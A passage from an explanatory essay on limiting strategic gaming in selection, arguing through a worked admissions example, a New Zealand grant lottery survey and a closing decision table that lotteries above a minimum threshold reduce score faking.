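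The earlier cut-off example shows how drawing lots lowers the value of passing. Acceptance was worth 1, people would fake up to 20 points to get it, and the 40 applicants with scores of 60 or more were qualified. Suppose the club now has only 20 places, so it sets a cut-off of 70 and draws lots among those who pass. If 40 people pass, each has a 50% chance of acceptance, which is worth 0.5, so nobody will fake more than 10 points. Only the 40 qualified applicants therefore pass.

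All 20 people the club admits are qualified. The qualified applicants spend 2.75 in total to pass, compared with 10.50 when passing guaranteed a place and the club needed a cut-off of 80 to keep out the unqualified. Frankel and Kartik cite a related result by Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg, who found that random allocation can improve accuracy and reduce what people spend on manipulation.

If the club draws lots among qualified applicants, it can't pick the best of them. This matters little if the differences above the minimum are mostly noise or gaming, as the disagreement between the NIPS committees suggests they sometimes are, but it matters a great deal if one applicant is far better than the rest. A selector can admit outstanding people directly and draw lots among the others, but then somebody has to judge who is outstanding, and applicants have a new threshold to aim for.

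Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded one type of grant by lottery among proposals that reviewers consider suitable. In a 2020 survey of applicants by Mengyao Liu and colleagues, 63% found a lottery acceptable for that type of grant, but only 40% did for other types. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent preparing their applications. This is evidence against the idea that a smaller reward will save much effort, though applicants may have been working only to meet the minimum.

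A lottery also gives people a reason to enter more than once, as the H-1B draw did before 2024, so it needs a reliable way to count each person once. If entry is easy, more unqualified people may apply, giving the reviewers who enforce the minimum more work and more chances to make mistakes.

### Choosing a response

| Condition | Response | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody can verify claims or results, and a caught applicant has something to lose | Audits with a known chance of detection and a moderate penalty | Whether the audit covers every profitable fake, and how often it accuses honest people |
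| Wanted people can produce some feature more cheaply than unwanted people can | A requirement based on that feature | Whether the difference reflects suitability or only money and free time |
| A feature is informative, but some people can inflate it more than others | A smaller weight than the latest data suggest | Whether the owner can resist refitting, and whether rivals will take advantage |
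| People gain by misstating what they want | A strategy-proof procedure | Whether lists have a length limit, and who controls the facts that give priority |
| Cases are rare and varied, or people deliberately create situations that the rule's writers thought too rare to cover | A standard, by itself or behind a simple rule | How often two judges agree, and whether applicants can choose their judge |
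| More people qualify than there are places, and finer ranking mostly measures noise or gaming | A lottery above a minimum | Whether each person can enter only once |
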